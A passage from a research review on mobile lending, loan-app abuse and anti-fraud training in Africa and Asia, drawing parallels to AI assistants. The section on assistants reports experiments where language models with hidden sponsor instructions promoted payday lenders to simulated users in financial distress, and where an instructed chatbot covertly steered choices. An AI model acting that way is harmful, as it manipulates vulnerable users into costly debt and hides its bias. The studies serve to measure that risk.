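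The improvement in coping was modest. Robinson and colleagues report that, among comparison-group households that suffered a shock, 68 percent cut their spending. Access to M-Shwari lowered this by 6.3 percentage points, so more than six in ten households still cut back. The Nigerian trial found no benefit, but its estimate was too imprecise to contradict the Kenyan one. The Kenyan comparison also cannot show what happens to people whose scores are far below the minimum, who may be the poorest or least experienced customers.

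The Malawian team used the same method and found that 55 percent of customers just below the cut-off were satisfied with their financial situation, and that the share was 12 percentage points higher among eligible customers. They found no clear effect on debt or savings. But borrowers near the cut-off took out less than $6 in total over nine months, so a large effect of any kind would have been surprising. IPA's evidence summary, *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit*, similarly notes that the average loan was under $3 in half of the studies of welfare effects.

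Summaries of this research tend to overstate the benefits it found. Robinson and colleagues and the VoxEU article both credit the Nigerian loans with improving financial health, but the trial's own paper reports that change as statistically insignificant. In *Strengthening Resilience and Financial Health through Digital Credit* (2026), the mobile operators' association GSMA refers to IPA's work when describing digital credit's potential to improve resilience and financial health. IPA itself concludes that most of the evidence indicates no effect on either, and a modest gain in well-being.

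### Debt trouble in Kenya

Surveys of borrowers show much more harm. For IPA's *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Kenya 2025*, Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues (2025) interviewed 1,000 users of phone-based finance at markets in Nairobi, Mombasa and two rural counties. About a third had used mobile loans. In the previous 12 months, 55 percent of these borrowers had failed to repay a loan on time, 35 percent had regretted taking on debt, and 48 percent had spent less on food to repay. One in three borrowers had several loans at once, and they were more likely to repay late.

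Debt collectors harassed 33 percent of people who used mobile loans, overdrafts, credit cards or instalment plans, mostly by phone or text. Women were more likely than men to report public shaming, physical intimidation and legal action, and to cut spending on food and school fees.

Some of these figures are easy to misuse. The survey's summary list labels the 55 percent as defaults, but the question was about late repayment, and many people who repay late eventually repay. The 48 percent appears in one place as a share of mobile borrowers and in another as a share of everyone with any of the four kinds of debt. The sample does not represent all Kenyan users. Half of it is urban, compared with a quarter of users nationally.

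Several answers support the idea that the product is to blame. Borrowers mostly chose a lender because it was easy to reach, and 76 percent had only ever used one. More than a quarter found it difficult to compare prices. Careful behaviour often went unrewarded. Of the 57 percent who had repaid their last loan early, only 36 percent said they paid less in fees or interest as a result.

Rates of late repayment also did not differ significantly between groups, including groups with different levels of schooling or financial literacy. This would be expected if the product mattered more than the borrower's knowledge, but the evidence is weak. With only about 330 mobile borrowers, the survey could easily miss a gap of 10 percentage points.

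### How mild averages and widespread distress fit together

Averages can hide losses here, as they did among the Kenyan shops. Suppose a loan is worth $4 to each of 85 borrowers, who use it to restock a stall or reach a clinic, and costs each of the other 15 borrowers $20 in fees and lost trade. The average gain across all 100 is 40 cents. A study that measured only the average would find a small benefit or none, even though 15 people had good reason to complain. Robinson and colleagues think effects almost certainly vary in this way, but the studies were too small to show who loses.

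The studies and the survey also cover different stages of borrowing. The Nigerian trial followed new customers of one large lender for three months, and Malawians had only one mobile loan of this kind available. By 2025 Kenyans had been borrowing by phone for 13 years, and one in three mobile borrowers had several loans at once. Someone who repays one loan with another can seem fine for months before the debts become unmanageable. Small lenders with worse practices rarely cooperate with researchers, so the welfare studies leave out the companies most likely to cause harm.

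The survey has no comparison group, however, so it cannot show how much of the distress comes from the loans. In an emergency, 81 percent of respondents would have struggled to raise $100 within a month. In Suri's study, most households that suffered a shock cut their spending whether or not they could get a loan. Some Kenyans who ate less to repay a lender would probably have eaten less anyway, perhaps at a worse moment.

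The evidence suggests that a first small loan from a large lender does the average borrower little harm and may bring some relief. The evidence is much weaker for people who read with difficulty, since borrowers in all three countries had several more years of schooling than the national average. IPA's *Mobile Instant Credit* concludes that risks are growing, especially for low-income people with little experience of formal finance. That conclusion is based on descriptive evidence, such as an estimate that credit bureaus had blacklisted 3.2 million Kenyans by 2020, mostly over mobile loans.

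### Loan apps that punish borrowers

The worst abuses involve smartphone apps whose lenders use a borrower's reputation as security. A person installs the app from an advertisement or a link, and before lending anything, the app requests access to her contacts and sometimes her photos and messages. Someone new to smartphones may take these requests for routine setup, but agreeing gives the lender a list of her relatives, employer and customers.

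The lender then takes its fee in advance. If she borrows $50 for a week and receives $35, she still owes $50, so she pays $15, or 43 percent, to use $35 for a week. If she cannot repay, the lender or a related app may offer another loan to cover the first, with another fee taken in advance. Collectors start calling her, then contact the people on her list and describe her as a thief or a fraud, to shame her into paying even if she has to borrow elsewhere.

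Regulators have documented loan apps misusing contact details to collect debts. In August 2021, Nigeria's information technology agency fined Soko Lending 10 million naira. Its app had access to borrowers' contacts, and when one man's account held too little for a repayment, the company messaged people who had nothing to do with the loan. In September 2023, Kenya's data protection commissioner fined Mulla Pride, the company behind the apps KeCredit and Faircash, almost 3 million shillings over threatening calls and messages that used contact details obtained from third parties. In India, a central bank working group counted about 1,100 loan apps in early 2021 and judged roughly 600 illegal. Hundreds of them were later removed from Google's app store.

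The least experienced users may have some protection from this abuse, because a loan menu on a basic phone cannot copy the contact list. In the Kenyan survey, most smartphone owners preferred such menus to apps for their transactions, especially those who were rural, older, poorer or less educated. A talking assistant could weaken that protection if it leads these people to switch to apps.

### What carries over to assistants

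The risk from fast mobile lending applies to assistants only when a conversation can commit the user to something. Someone who asks an assistant about loans and gets an answer in five seconds still has time to reconsider. An assistant that also submits the application removes that pause, much as the mobile loan menu did. The pause probably has some value, because in a Mexican study that Robinson and colleagues review, roughly doubling borrowers' wait reduced defaults by 21 percent.

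Assistants could be even less transparent than mobile lenders. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) explains how a company might pay to have its product included in the material an assistant uses to write an answer. The user would then read or hear the advertisement as part of the advice. Journalists and regulators can check the prices on a loan menu because they are usually the same for everybody, but an assistant words its answer for one person, and others might never see it.

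Users also tell assistants about their debts, illnesses and family quarrels because they want help, whereas a lending app has to infer from phone records that someone is short of money. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants considered a hypothetical free chatbot that shows advertisements based on users' conversations. They feared that it would steer people who discuss debt towards predatory financial products.

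The incentive now exists, however. Google extended advertising to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the ChatGPT test was earning at a rate of about $100 million a year within six weeks. A company that depends on advertising earns more when people use its assistant more, and lenders have an obvious reason to advertise alongside advice to people short of money.

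Maier and colleagues come closest to testing an assistant that steers people into debt. They repeated experiments from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) on how language models behave when the company running them wants something different from what the user needs. In one experiment, the assistant had hidden instructions to promote three sponsors, all payday lenders, which offer expensive loans that last until the borrower is next paid. A simulated user then described financial distress. Two older OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and ten models with freely downloadable weights did so in 958 of 1,000.

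The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because a program counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if the reply advised against one. The researchers read 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2 percent, but 30 replies are too few to support such a precise estimate. Even if none of the 30 was counted wrongly, the true share of wrongly counted replies could be close to 10 percent. Most models would still have followed the instruction most of the time. The study didn't test any of the newest commercial models, so current assistants from the leading companies may behave better.

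GPT-4o, one of the two OpenAI models, promoted sponsored study tools in only 4 of 100 replies to a maths question that it could solve itself, but it promoted payday lenders every time. This may be because a loan looks relevant to someone who has run out of money, while a study tool is unnecessary when the assistant can give the answer. If so, training an assistant to leave out irrelevant advertising would not protect people in debt, because loan advertisements seem relevant to them.

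*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) indicates how often such steering might work on real people. In its experiment, 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. Of the participants who used a search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one. Of those who used a chatbot that only displayed sponsored books first, 26.8 percent did, which is not significantly more. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, the share rose to 61.2 percent, and only about 22 percent of those participants noticed any bias. The share was still 55.5 percent when the researchers also labelled the sponsored books and warned participants beforehand.

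The chat format alone therefore had little effect, while the instruction to persuade had a large one. This matters for the analogy because users and outside critics can see the format but normally not the instruction. However, the experiment involved free books and people who read a lot. Borrowers might be more careful with a loan than with a novel, and people who read with difficulty might be easier or harder to persuade.

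### What does not carry over

An assistant could tell the borrower in Malawi that her wallet already holds enough to repay the loan, and that waiting until tomorrow will cost her 12.5 percent. It could also state a fee as an amount of money and compare two lenders aloud, repeating the answer as often as she likes. More than a quarter of Kenyan mobile borrowers found these tasks difficult.

An assistant's explanation of a loan can only be as accurate as the information it draws on. An assistant that looked up Kutchova's late fee on Airtel's website would have confidently quoted 2.5 percent, which was wrong. A better model would not have fixed the error, because the true charge was in the lender's records and in messages to people who had already borrowed. Assistants will do little to make lending more transparent unless lenders have to publish accurate prices.

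Most companies that run assistants also don't earn more when a user misses a deadline, because their money comes from subscriptions, advertising or donors. A bad answer doesn't create a debt that somebody will try to collect, either. A farmer can stop using an advice line without owing it anything, while a borrower who stops using a lending app may still get calls at work.

Advertising may even help some novice users. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of companies that sell both subscriptions and advertising, finds that advertising revenue can make it worthwhile to serve people who would otherwise get nothing useful. It also finds that better answers can make the advertising more valuable, which gives the company a reason to improve them. Too many advertisements make the service less useful, so the company has some reason to limit them, but only if users can notice the decline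 and leave. In the Kenyan survey, 17 percent of borrowers chose their lender because they had no other option.

The comparison with lending therefore fits some assistants much better than others. It fits poorly for a donor-funded farm advice line that has nothing to sell, although that could change if the donors leave and a fertiliser company or lender starts funding it. It fits best for an assistant that earns a commission on each loan and can complete the application in the same conversation. The company running that assistant would earn more when users borrowed more, even if it never collected a late fee. So far the evidence of steering comes from studies using simulated customers and free books, and none of them documents a real assistant leading a real customer into debt.

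## The case for training users, and what the trials of training and warnings found

Some researchers and consumer educators think users need more skill to protect themselves. Bird and Mazer (2026), in *Building critical capabilities against digital deception*, make this argument about mobile money, which they believe has shifted risk onto customers who make urgent decisions on basic phones and have little recourse afterwards. They consider general awareness of fraud insufficient and want consumer protection to build "critical capabilities", such as telling an honest contact from a deceptive one, checking a claim, and knowing when to pause, refuse or report.

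Training users has some appeal because companies can detect fraud, but fraudsters adapt faster than enforcement does. People also keep the skills they learn, so someone who gets used to checking a caller's story might do the same with a lender or an AI assistant. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly argues that people who understand what AI systems can and cannot do are better able to decide when to rely on them. The Kenyan business trial gives this some support, because stronger and weaker business owners received similar advice but differed in which advice they followed.

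But training has to change what people do, and better knowledge doesn't guarantee that. A recorded lesson in Malawi improved borrowers' understanding of their loans, and they then borrowed slightly more. The most useful trials therefore measure people's decisions or losses as well as their knowledge.

### Common tips in Kenya

Banks and telecom companies mostly rely on short tips. Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023), in *Can you spot a scam?*, tested such tips in an online experiment with 1,000 Kenyans. They collected real text messages from scammers, banks and telecom companies, and chose 12 that were hard to classify. Participants saw the messages in two blocks, each with four scams and two genuine messages. They marked each message as a scam or not and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

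Between the blocks, a random half of the participants spent about a minute clicking through a graphic of common tips. The tips warned about spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for a PIN or password. The table shows results from the second block for participants who earned nothing for correct answers.

| | Without tips | Change with tips |
|---|---|---|
| Scams identified | 69% | +8 points |
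| Genuine messages identified | 71% | −9 points |
| All messages classified correctly | 70% | +2 points, not statistically significant |
| Average confidence | 4.20 | +0.12 |

Tips made people better at spotting scams and worse at recognising genuine messages. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this, because participants paid 10 shillings for each correct answer showed much the same pattern.

### How caution can pass for skill

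Scam identification ability is the share of messages, fraudulent and genuine, that a person classifies correctly. Genuine messages count because someone who trusted nothing would catch every scam. The combined score can still be misleading when a test contains more scams than genuine messages. The four invented results below are from a test with the same mix as the Kenyan one.

| | Scams marked as scams | Genuine messages marked as scams | Correct |
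|---|---|---|---|
| Amina guesses | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 6 |
| Amina suspects everything | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 6 |
| Beatrice before tips | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 5 of 6 |
| Beatrice after tips | 4 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 5 of 6 |

Amina's score rises from 50 to 67 percent, although she is no better at telling scams from genuine messages. Beatrice catches one more scam but now rejects a genuine message, perhaps from her bank, so her score stays the same.

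A simple way to separate skill from caution is to take the share of scams a person marks as scams and subtract the share of genuine messages she marks as scams. Amina's result is zero both times, and Beatrice's falls from 75 points to 50. For the Kenyan participants, the result was 40 points without tips (69 minus 29) and 39 points with them (77 minus 38). The tips made people more suspicious but barely changed their skill. Overall accuracy rose by 2 points only because the test had twice as many scams as genuine messages.

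Tips that make people more cautious can still do more good than harm. Suppose someone receives nine genuine messages for every scam. Out of 1,000 messages, the tips would help her catch 8 more scams and lead her to reject 81 more genuine messages. She is better off overall if falling for a scam harms her more than about ten times as much as ignoring a genuine message. It often will, since many genuine messages are advertisements, but others matter a great deal, such as the text message in which Malawian borrowers first saw the real late fee. The balance is probably better in practice, because the researchers picked difficult messages. With the easier ones, tips helped people spot scams without making them reject more genuine messages.

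The companies are partly to blame. Of the four genuine messages, tips clearly reduced accuracy on the two that had a feature the tips warn against. Kubilay and colleagues also came across shortened links, urgent wording and text in capitals in other official messages from banks and Safaricom. As long as companies write like this, customers who follow the standard advice will distrust their genuine messages.

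Tips seem to have raised overall accuracy only among people with education beyond secondary school and people who used at least five kinds of digital financial service. If so, tips widen the gap between experienced and inexperienced users. The evidence is only suggestive, because about 270 people, or 27 percent of the sample, had no education beyond secondary school, and they were spread over four groups. The study also measured schooling rather than reading ability. Everyone in it could read an online survey, and 99 percent used the internet on their phone. People who read with difficulty would presumably get even less from written tips.

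### Longer training in Nigeria

A minute of tips may be too little. Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*, tested training of up to 25 minutes. They brought 780 people, mostly small business owners, to a laboratory in the northern Nigerian city of Zaria. One group got no training, and another read a general warning. A third group read and heard seven signs of fraud, wrote down what they remembered, then heard the list again to fill the gaps. The last group did the same with examples added. Everyone then judged 20 invented scenarios, half of them fraudulent.

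None of the training improved accuracy. Participants without training judged 61 percent of scenarios correctly (67 percent of the fraudulent ones and 55 percent of the genuine ones). Byrne and colleagues caution that they could have missed a small effect, but their estimates make a gain of more than two or three percentage points unlikely.

The longest training may have made people more suspicious, as the tips did in Kenya. Participants who received it correctly identified 3 percentage points more of the fraudulent scenarios and 5 percentage points fewer of the genuine ones, though chance could explain either result. IPA's *Evaluating Digital Fraud Prevention Methods for Small Businesses in Nigeria* reports the gain as 3.2 percentage points but the loss as 8 percent, and mixing the two units makes the loss look larger relative to the gain than it was.

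People who learned the seven signs became 3 to 5 percent more confident in their judgements, and those who learned them without examples also trusted financial providers more. All three trained groups did about 15 percent better on a short quiz about fraud four weeks later, but the training did not make them better at spotting it. The added confidence could make people careless, although the study did not track whether anyone later lost money.

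Few of these participants were novice users. More than half had attended college or university, and at least 90 percent had access to a smartphone. Byrne and colleagues found no consistent sign that the training worked better for some groups than for others.

They also tried to spare people from having to judge messages themselves. Amana Market, the online farm market that recruited the participants, gave each of them a five-digit code that would show its messages were genuine. Three weeks later it texted everyone to ask for their month and year of birth, and included the code for a random half. About a quarter of each group replied. People who did not reply mostly said they had been busy or had forgotten, so the result is weak evidence on whether such codes can build trust.

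### A voice game in Uganda

The most encouraging trial tested a phone game with 27,162 mobile money users in Uganda (Bird and Mazer, 2026, *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud*). The game uses interactive voice response, so callers don't need to read. They follow Sarah and Robert, a couple with a small business, as one stranger asks for a PIN, another poses as the mobile money company, and a third offers a prize. The caller presses a key to choose what the couple should do, then hears what happens. The game takes 18 minutes on average.

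The training teaches a routine called "stop, check, act", which IPA compares to crossing a street. Suppose a man calls a trader and tells her that her account will close unless she confirms her PIN. She stops by ending the call, so she doesn't have to decide while he is talking whether he is honest. She checks by ringing the company's official number or asking someone she trusts. Then she acts, in this case by reporting the man's number.

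The researchers surveyed users six to nine months later. IPA reports these results, all statistically significant:

| Share of respondents who | Comparison group | Trained group |
|---|---|---|
| Lost money to fraud in the past six months | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Lost money to fraud, women only | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Shared their phone, SIM or PIN details | 19.7% | 17.6% |
| Checked for unknown SIM cards under their national ID | 21.2% | 24.9% |
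| Made a formal complaint of any type | 18.7% | 24.7% |
| Saved with mobile money | 37.0% | 39.9% |

Bird and Mazer summarise the first row as trained users "losing 20% less money to fraud", but it means that a fifth fewer people lost any money. GASA's *What Uganda's IVR Trial Shows About Practice-Based Scam Prevention*, an article by an alliance of anti-fraud organisations, uses the two descriptions interchangeably. The total amount lost could have fallen by more or less than a fifth, depending on how much the people who avoided a loss would otherwise have lost.

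Most of the benefit may have gone to women. In the trained group, 5.7 percent of women and 5.7 percent of all respondents lost money, so the share of men must have been about the same. If half the respondents were women, the share of men who lost money fell only from 5.9 to 5.7 percent.

Bird and Mazer also texted reminders to some people who had not played the game. The reminders did not measurably improve their ability to deal with fraud or prompt them to complain more, but complaints rose among trained users who received the same information. The researchers conclude that reminders activate skills people already have but cannot create them.

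IPA's *Can Interactive Mobile Phone Games Help Consumers Detect and Prevent Fraud* reports that everyone in the group trained with the game also received seven text messages, while the untrained people who were sent messages got two. The trial shows that two messages on their own did little, but it cannot separate the effect of the game from that of the seven messages that followed it.

### How far to trust the Ugandan result

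The figures on losses are self-reported. In the comparison group, 71 of every 1,000 respondents told interviewers they had lost money, compared with 57 of every 1,000 in the trained group. Someone who has just taken a course on avoiding fraud may be embarrassed to admit falling for it. Even if fraud hit both groups equally, the whole difference could appear if one in five trained victims kept quiet or did not answer the survey. The bias could also run the other way, because trained people may recognise frauds that others would put down to bad luck. Bird and Mazer's two-page brief does not report how many people in each group dropped out before the survey, which would help to settle this.

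The game's completion rate was high but may be hard to repeat. Of the 10,656 people who chose to play, 93 percent finished both levels, or about 73 percent of everyone offered the game. However, IPA reports that players earned 1,000 Ugandan shillings, about 27 US cents, for each level they completed, and fewer people would probably finish without payment. Bird and Mazer assume the same completion rate when they estimate that offering the game to 11.4 million Ugandans would save up to $4.5 million a year, at a delivery cost of about $30,000 if phone companies waive their charges. Paying 8.3 million finishers at the trial's rate would add about $4.5 million to that cost.

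Bird and Mazer evaluated a game they had helped create with IPA and Viamo, the company that runs the phone service, so all of them have reasons to want it to succeed. But IPA's consumer protection programme also funded the disappointing trials in Kenya and Nigeria, so the studies it funds do not seem to report only good results. A repeat of the trial by people with no stake in the game would be valuable.

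The telecom regulator's complaint records are evidence that doesn't depend on people's memory or honesty. According to the brief, training raised the share of users who filed fraud complaints by 0.36 percentage points from a base of 0.7 percent. That is an increase of about 51 percent, but the brief's headline figure is 67 percent. An increase of 67 percent would require a base of about 0.54 percent, which is too low to round to 0.7. Bird and Mazer may have calculated it against the untrained people who received reminders, who complained less than people who received nothing, but the brief does not explain the figure.

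With either figure, about 36 more people in every 10,000 complained to the regulator. This is good evidence that training changed behaviour, though it does not show that people lost less money. In the survey, 24.7 percent of trained users said they had made a formal complaint, but only about 1 percent appear in the regulator's figures for fraud. Many may have complained to their mobile money company about something other than fraud, and the two sources may cover different periods, but the gap is still a reason to treat the survey with caution.

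Trained users also saved and borrowed more through mobile money and felt safer using it. Bird and Mazer interpret this as evidence that trained users could tell honest contacts from dishonest ones. The Nigerian trial makes that doubtful, because training there increased trust without improving detection. Extra borrowing is also not clearly a benefit, given the debt problems among mobile borrowers in Kenya.

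The published results don't separate participants by schooling or reading ability, so they don't show whether people who read with difficulty gained as much as others. The participants already used Viamo's phone service, and people who have never used a voice menu might find the game harder.

### What may separate practice from tips

Training time is unlikely to explain why the Ugandan game succeeded where other training failed, because the longest Nigerian session took longer than the game. Audio doesn't fully explain the difference either, since the Nigerian participants heard the warning signs read aloud.

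Feedback is a more likely explanation. Ugandan players made a choice and immediately heard its consequences. In Nigeria, participants became slightly less accurate as they worked through the 20 scenarios, which suggests that seeing many examples doesn't teach people much by itself.

The content of the lesson may matter even more. People who follow tips classify a message by its features, but scammers can write without spelling mistakes, and honest companies send shortened links. "Stop, check, act" works even if the user can't tell whether a message is genuine. If her bank sent it, she can confirm that by calling the bank, so a user who is wrongly suspicious loses only a few minutes and still gets the notice. This could reduce the trade-off between catching scams and trusting genuine messages, provided she has someone reliable to ask.

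These explanations remain guesses because the trials measured different things. Kubilay and Byrne tested people's judgement within minutes, while Bird and Mazer asked about losses months later. Tips may also reduce losses simply by making people wary, and the Ugandan players might have done no better on the Kenyan test. Bird and Mazer credit practice for the game's success, but they did not compare the game with tips of the same length.

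Two other trials could help. Jang, King and Putman (2023) registered a field trial, *Reducing Non-Institutional Fraud and Building Trust in a Digital Market Platform*, with about 3,600 Nigerian business owners. A third were to receive three phone calls with warning signs and practice scenarios, after which the caller would explain the right answers. The planned outcomes include whether people complied with real scammers and lost money, but the registry entry gives no results. Barasa (2026) registered an online experiment in Kenya, *Effects of Fraud on Digital Services Use*, that measures how people respond to genuine and fraudulent messages after getting feedback on how well they identify scams.

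### Teaching people about AI

Very little of the research on AI literacy concerns novice users, and much of it measures only how much people think they have learned. The best evidence of a change in behaviour comes from *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 274 adults in the United States. One group watched a video on the history of AI. The other played the part of a language model in training, for example by predicting the next word or choosing the reply that would earn a higher reward. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money for no particular reason, or recommended hotels while favouring some of them.

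The role-play reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42 percent. If 50 in 100 people would otherwise have given in, about 37 would after the role-play. The true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from close to zero to two thirds.

The lesson may also have worked partly by making people more cautious in general, as the tips did in Kenya. Participants became harder to persuade to give to the charity as well as to the chatbot that was only meant to get money. Fan and colleagues argue that participants could still tell the two apart, because those who paid gave more to the charity after the lesson and less to the other chatbot. But this comparison leaves out everyone who refused, and each version of the experiment had only about 46 participants to begin with. The researchers also tested people straight after the lesson, so the effect may not last.

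Training has had mixed results in helping users deal with wrong answers. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 experiment titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. Students are an unusual group because they are used to lessons and have teachers who can correct them.

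Other studies are less informative about safety. *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* (2025) found that older adults scored higher on AI literacy after using a teaching chatbot. The study had no comparison group, and many participants were highly educated and already had experience with AI.

In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 87 university educators to build and test chatbots, and studied what the educators did rather than quiz scores. The educators mostly tested their chatbots with ordinary requests, and missed 74 percent of the ways people later tried to misuse the chatbots. If trained educators overlook so much, a short course is unlikely to teach someone new to the internet to anticipate an assistant's failures.

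Of the groups studied, India's community health workers are the most like novice users. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which these workers knew little about AI, welcomed it and often assumed it could not be wrong. When researchers added simple visual explanations to an AI system's diagnoses, many workers misread the explanations. Teaching people how AI works may therefore backfire unless designers first test the explanations with their intended users. None of these studies shows that training makes novice users safer with an AI assistant.

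### Why scam training may not carry over to assistants

Spotting a scam and spotting an assistant's wrong answer take different skills. A scammer usually gives himself away by asking for money or a PIN and by hurrying his victim. An assistant that gives a farmer the wrong planting date does neither, and its wrong answers sound like its right ones, so she has no warning signs to learn.

Extra caution also does more harm with an assistant, because most of its answers are right. The invented novice user described earlier gets 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Suppose a lesson affected her as the tips affected Kenyans, so that she acted on wrong answers 8 percentage points less often and on right answers 9 points less often. Over 100 questions, she would avoid about $12 in losses. But if each right answer she acts on is worth $5, she would also lose about $43 in benefits. The lesson would leave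 her better off only if a right answer was worth less than about $1.40.

"Stop, check, act" may be more useful with an assistant that takes actions, because a person can stop before a payment and check the name and amount. It is harder to apply to advice, because people without an adviser may have no way to check what an assistant tells them. Some will use the assistant for the "check" step, asking it whether a message that appears to be from their bank is real. Their safety then depends on the assistant's ability to identify scams, which training users will not improve.

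## Whether less experienced users lose more to mobile money fraud

When researchers asked thousands of mobile money users what they had lost to fraud, less educated and poorer people mostly did not report losing money more often than others, although there is some reason to think that a loss hurts them more. Fraudsters contact users of every kind, so these reports partly test the assumption that inexperienced users suffer most when something goes wrong. Supporters of AI assistants, critics who compare them with mobile lenders, and advocates of training all tend to make this assumption, but nobody has tested it for assistants.

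### How the common frauds work

In Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania, the most common trick is the false reversal request. Suppose a trader gets a text message that looks like her mobile money company's notice of a 2,000-shilling deposit. A man then calls, says he typed the wrong number and asks her to send the money back. There was no deposit, so she pays him out of her own balance. The story is believable because 80 percent of Kenyan users have sent money to a wrong number at least once. The trick exploits honesty rather than greed, and being good with a phone protects her only if she thinks to check her balance first.

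Other fraudsters call customers and pose as the mobile money company. They warn of a problem with the account, then ask for the customer's PIN or talk her through menu steps that approve a payment. CGAP's *Fraud in Mobile Financial Services*, a 2017 brief from a financial inclusion group based at the World Bank, describes a version called a SIM swap, in which the fraudster takes over the victim's whole wallet by getting her phone number moved to a SIM card he holds.

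In fake prize fraud, a caller tells his target that she has won a prize in a promotion and must pay to claim it. Free money and prizes are the most common lures in Bangladesh and the Philippines. Filipinos also often encounter romance scams, in which the fraudster pretends to be in love.

Overcharging by mobile money agents is harder for the victim to detect. An agent may ask for a small fee on a deposit, which is typically free, or add to the official charge for a withdrawal. A price list on the wall helps only people who can read it, and IPA's *Understanding Digital Financial Services Consumers in Tanzania* (2026) reports that 2.2 percent of consumers said agents told them the fee without being asked. In IPA's 2025 surveys, 8 percent of Ugandans, 7 percent of Bangladeshis and 6 percent of Tanzanians said they had paid an extra fee on their last visit. Customers who did not know the right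 price could not have noticed an extra fee. IPA counts overcharging separately from fraud, so the losses below exclude it.

### Who reports attempts and losses

In 2025, IPA asked similar questions of people who use phone-based finance in several countries. Blackmon and colleagues wrote the Kenyan report, which supplied the debt figures discussed earlier. They also wrote *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Uganda 2025* (Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues, 2025), *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Tanzania 2025* (Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues, 2025) and *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Bangladesh 2025* (Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues, 2026). The fifth source is IPA's *Philippines 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (2026).

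Interviewers approached about 1,000 people in each country at markets in the two largest cities and two rural districts. Everyone had used mobile money, mobile banking or a mobile money agent in the past year. The samples are not representative of each country's users. Half of the Ugandan respondents lived in cities, for example, compared with 19 percent of users nationally.

The table shows what people reported for the previous 12 months, the median amount victims lost the last time they lost money, and which groups reported significantly more attempts or losses.

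| | Met an attempt | Lost money | Median loss | More attempts among | More losses among |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 70% | 14% | $19 | Rural, older | Urban, middle-aged |
| Uganda | 61% | 9% | $22 | Urban, middle-aged, better educated, less poor, more financially literate | Urban, better educated |
| Tanzania | 86% | 6% | $24 | Rural, older | Less poor, less financially literate |
| Bangladesh | 21% | 6% | $17 | Rural, middle-aged, male, better educated | Rural, middle-aged |
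| Philippines | 18% | 8% | $29 | Urban, older, less educated, more financially literate | Urban |

Less educated people did not report significantly more losses in any of the five countries, and in Uganda better educated people did. Poorer people did not report more losses in any country either. In Tanzania, less financially literate users were more likely to have lost money, as were less poor users. The financial literacy result is the only one that fits the common assumption that less experienced users lose more.

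These comparisons measure only some kinds of inexperience. IPA divided respondents by gender, age, schooling, poverty, financial literacy and whether they lived in a city, but not by how long they had used a phone or mobile money. The financial literacy test required correct answers to three of four questions on subjects such as inflation and compound interest, and someone can fail it but still know not to tell a caller their PIN. In Kenya, 71 percent of respondents failed.

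The samples are also too small to rule out moderate differences. About 220 of the Kenyan respondents had no secondary schooling. If 19 percent of them and 14 percent of everyone else had lost money, a survey of this size would miss the difference about half the time. The Tanzanian result could be a fluke. Dividing people in six ways, in five countries, for both attempts and losses, gives 60 comparisons. Even if there were no real differences, about three of these would look significant by the usual statistical standard.

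The surveys make it unlikely that people with little schooling lose money several times as often as other people, unless the answers are badly biased. But they do not show that novice users lose money no more often than everyone else.

### Exposure can hide vulnerability

People who use mobile money more give fraudsters more opportunities. In Uganda, better educated, better-off and more financially literate respondents used more providers, and better-off respondents also used more banking and debt services. They probably keep more money in their accounts. The breakdown of losses may also cover people's whole lives rather than the past year, in which case long-standing users have had more time to lose money.

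A single fraud attempt rarely succeeds. Kenyans typically encounter about one a month. Out of every 100 people, 70 encountered at least one attempt and 14 lost money. If all 70 encountered one a month, they would have faced about 840 attempts in a year, or roughly 60 for every victim. Because each attempt is so unlikely to succeed, a person's risk depends heavily on how many they encounter, as the invented users below show.

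| | Attempts in a year | Chance of falling for each | Chance of losing money in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced user | 24 | 1% | 21% |
| Novice user | 8 | 2% | 15% |
| The same novice after she starts using her phone more | 24 | 2% | 38% |

Suppose a novice is twice as likely as an experienced user to fall for any given scam, but encounters fewer than half as many scams because she is online less often. A survey would then find that fewer novices lose money. If an AI assistant or a cheap smartphone brought novices online every day, they could become the more frequent victims even if they were no easier to deceive than before.

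Smartphones are a likely source of this extra exposure. In Kenya, 6 percent of respondents had lost money to fraudulent financial apps in the past year. If the 14 percent who lost money to any fraud includes them, as the wording suggests, more than two in five fraud victims lost money to such apps. The share was a third in Uganda and about half in the other three countries. Poorer, rural and less educated people more often use basic phones, which can't run these apps or abusive loan apps. They would lose that protection if they switched to a smartphone to use an assistant.

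The number of fraud attempts doesn't fully explain losses. Urban Kenyans reported more losses than rural Kenyans despite reporting fewer attempts. They may have had more money in their wallets or more apps on their phones. Rural Kenyans may also be more careful, or remember failed attempts better.

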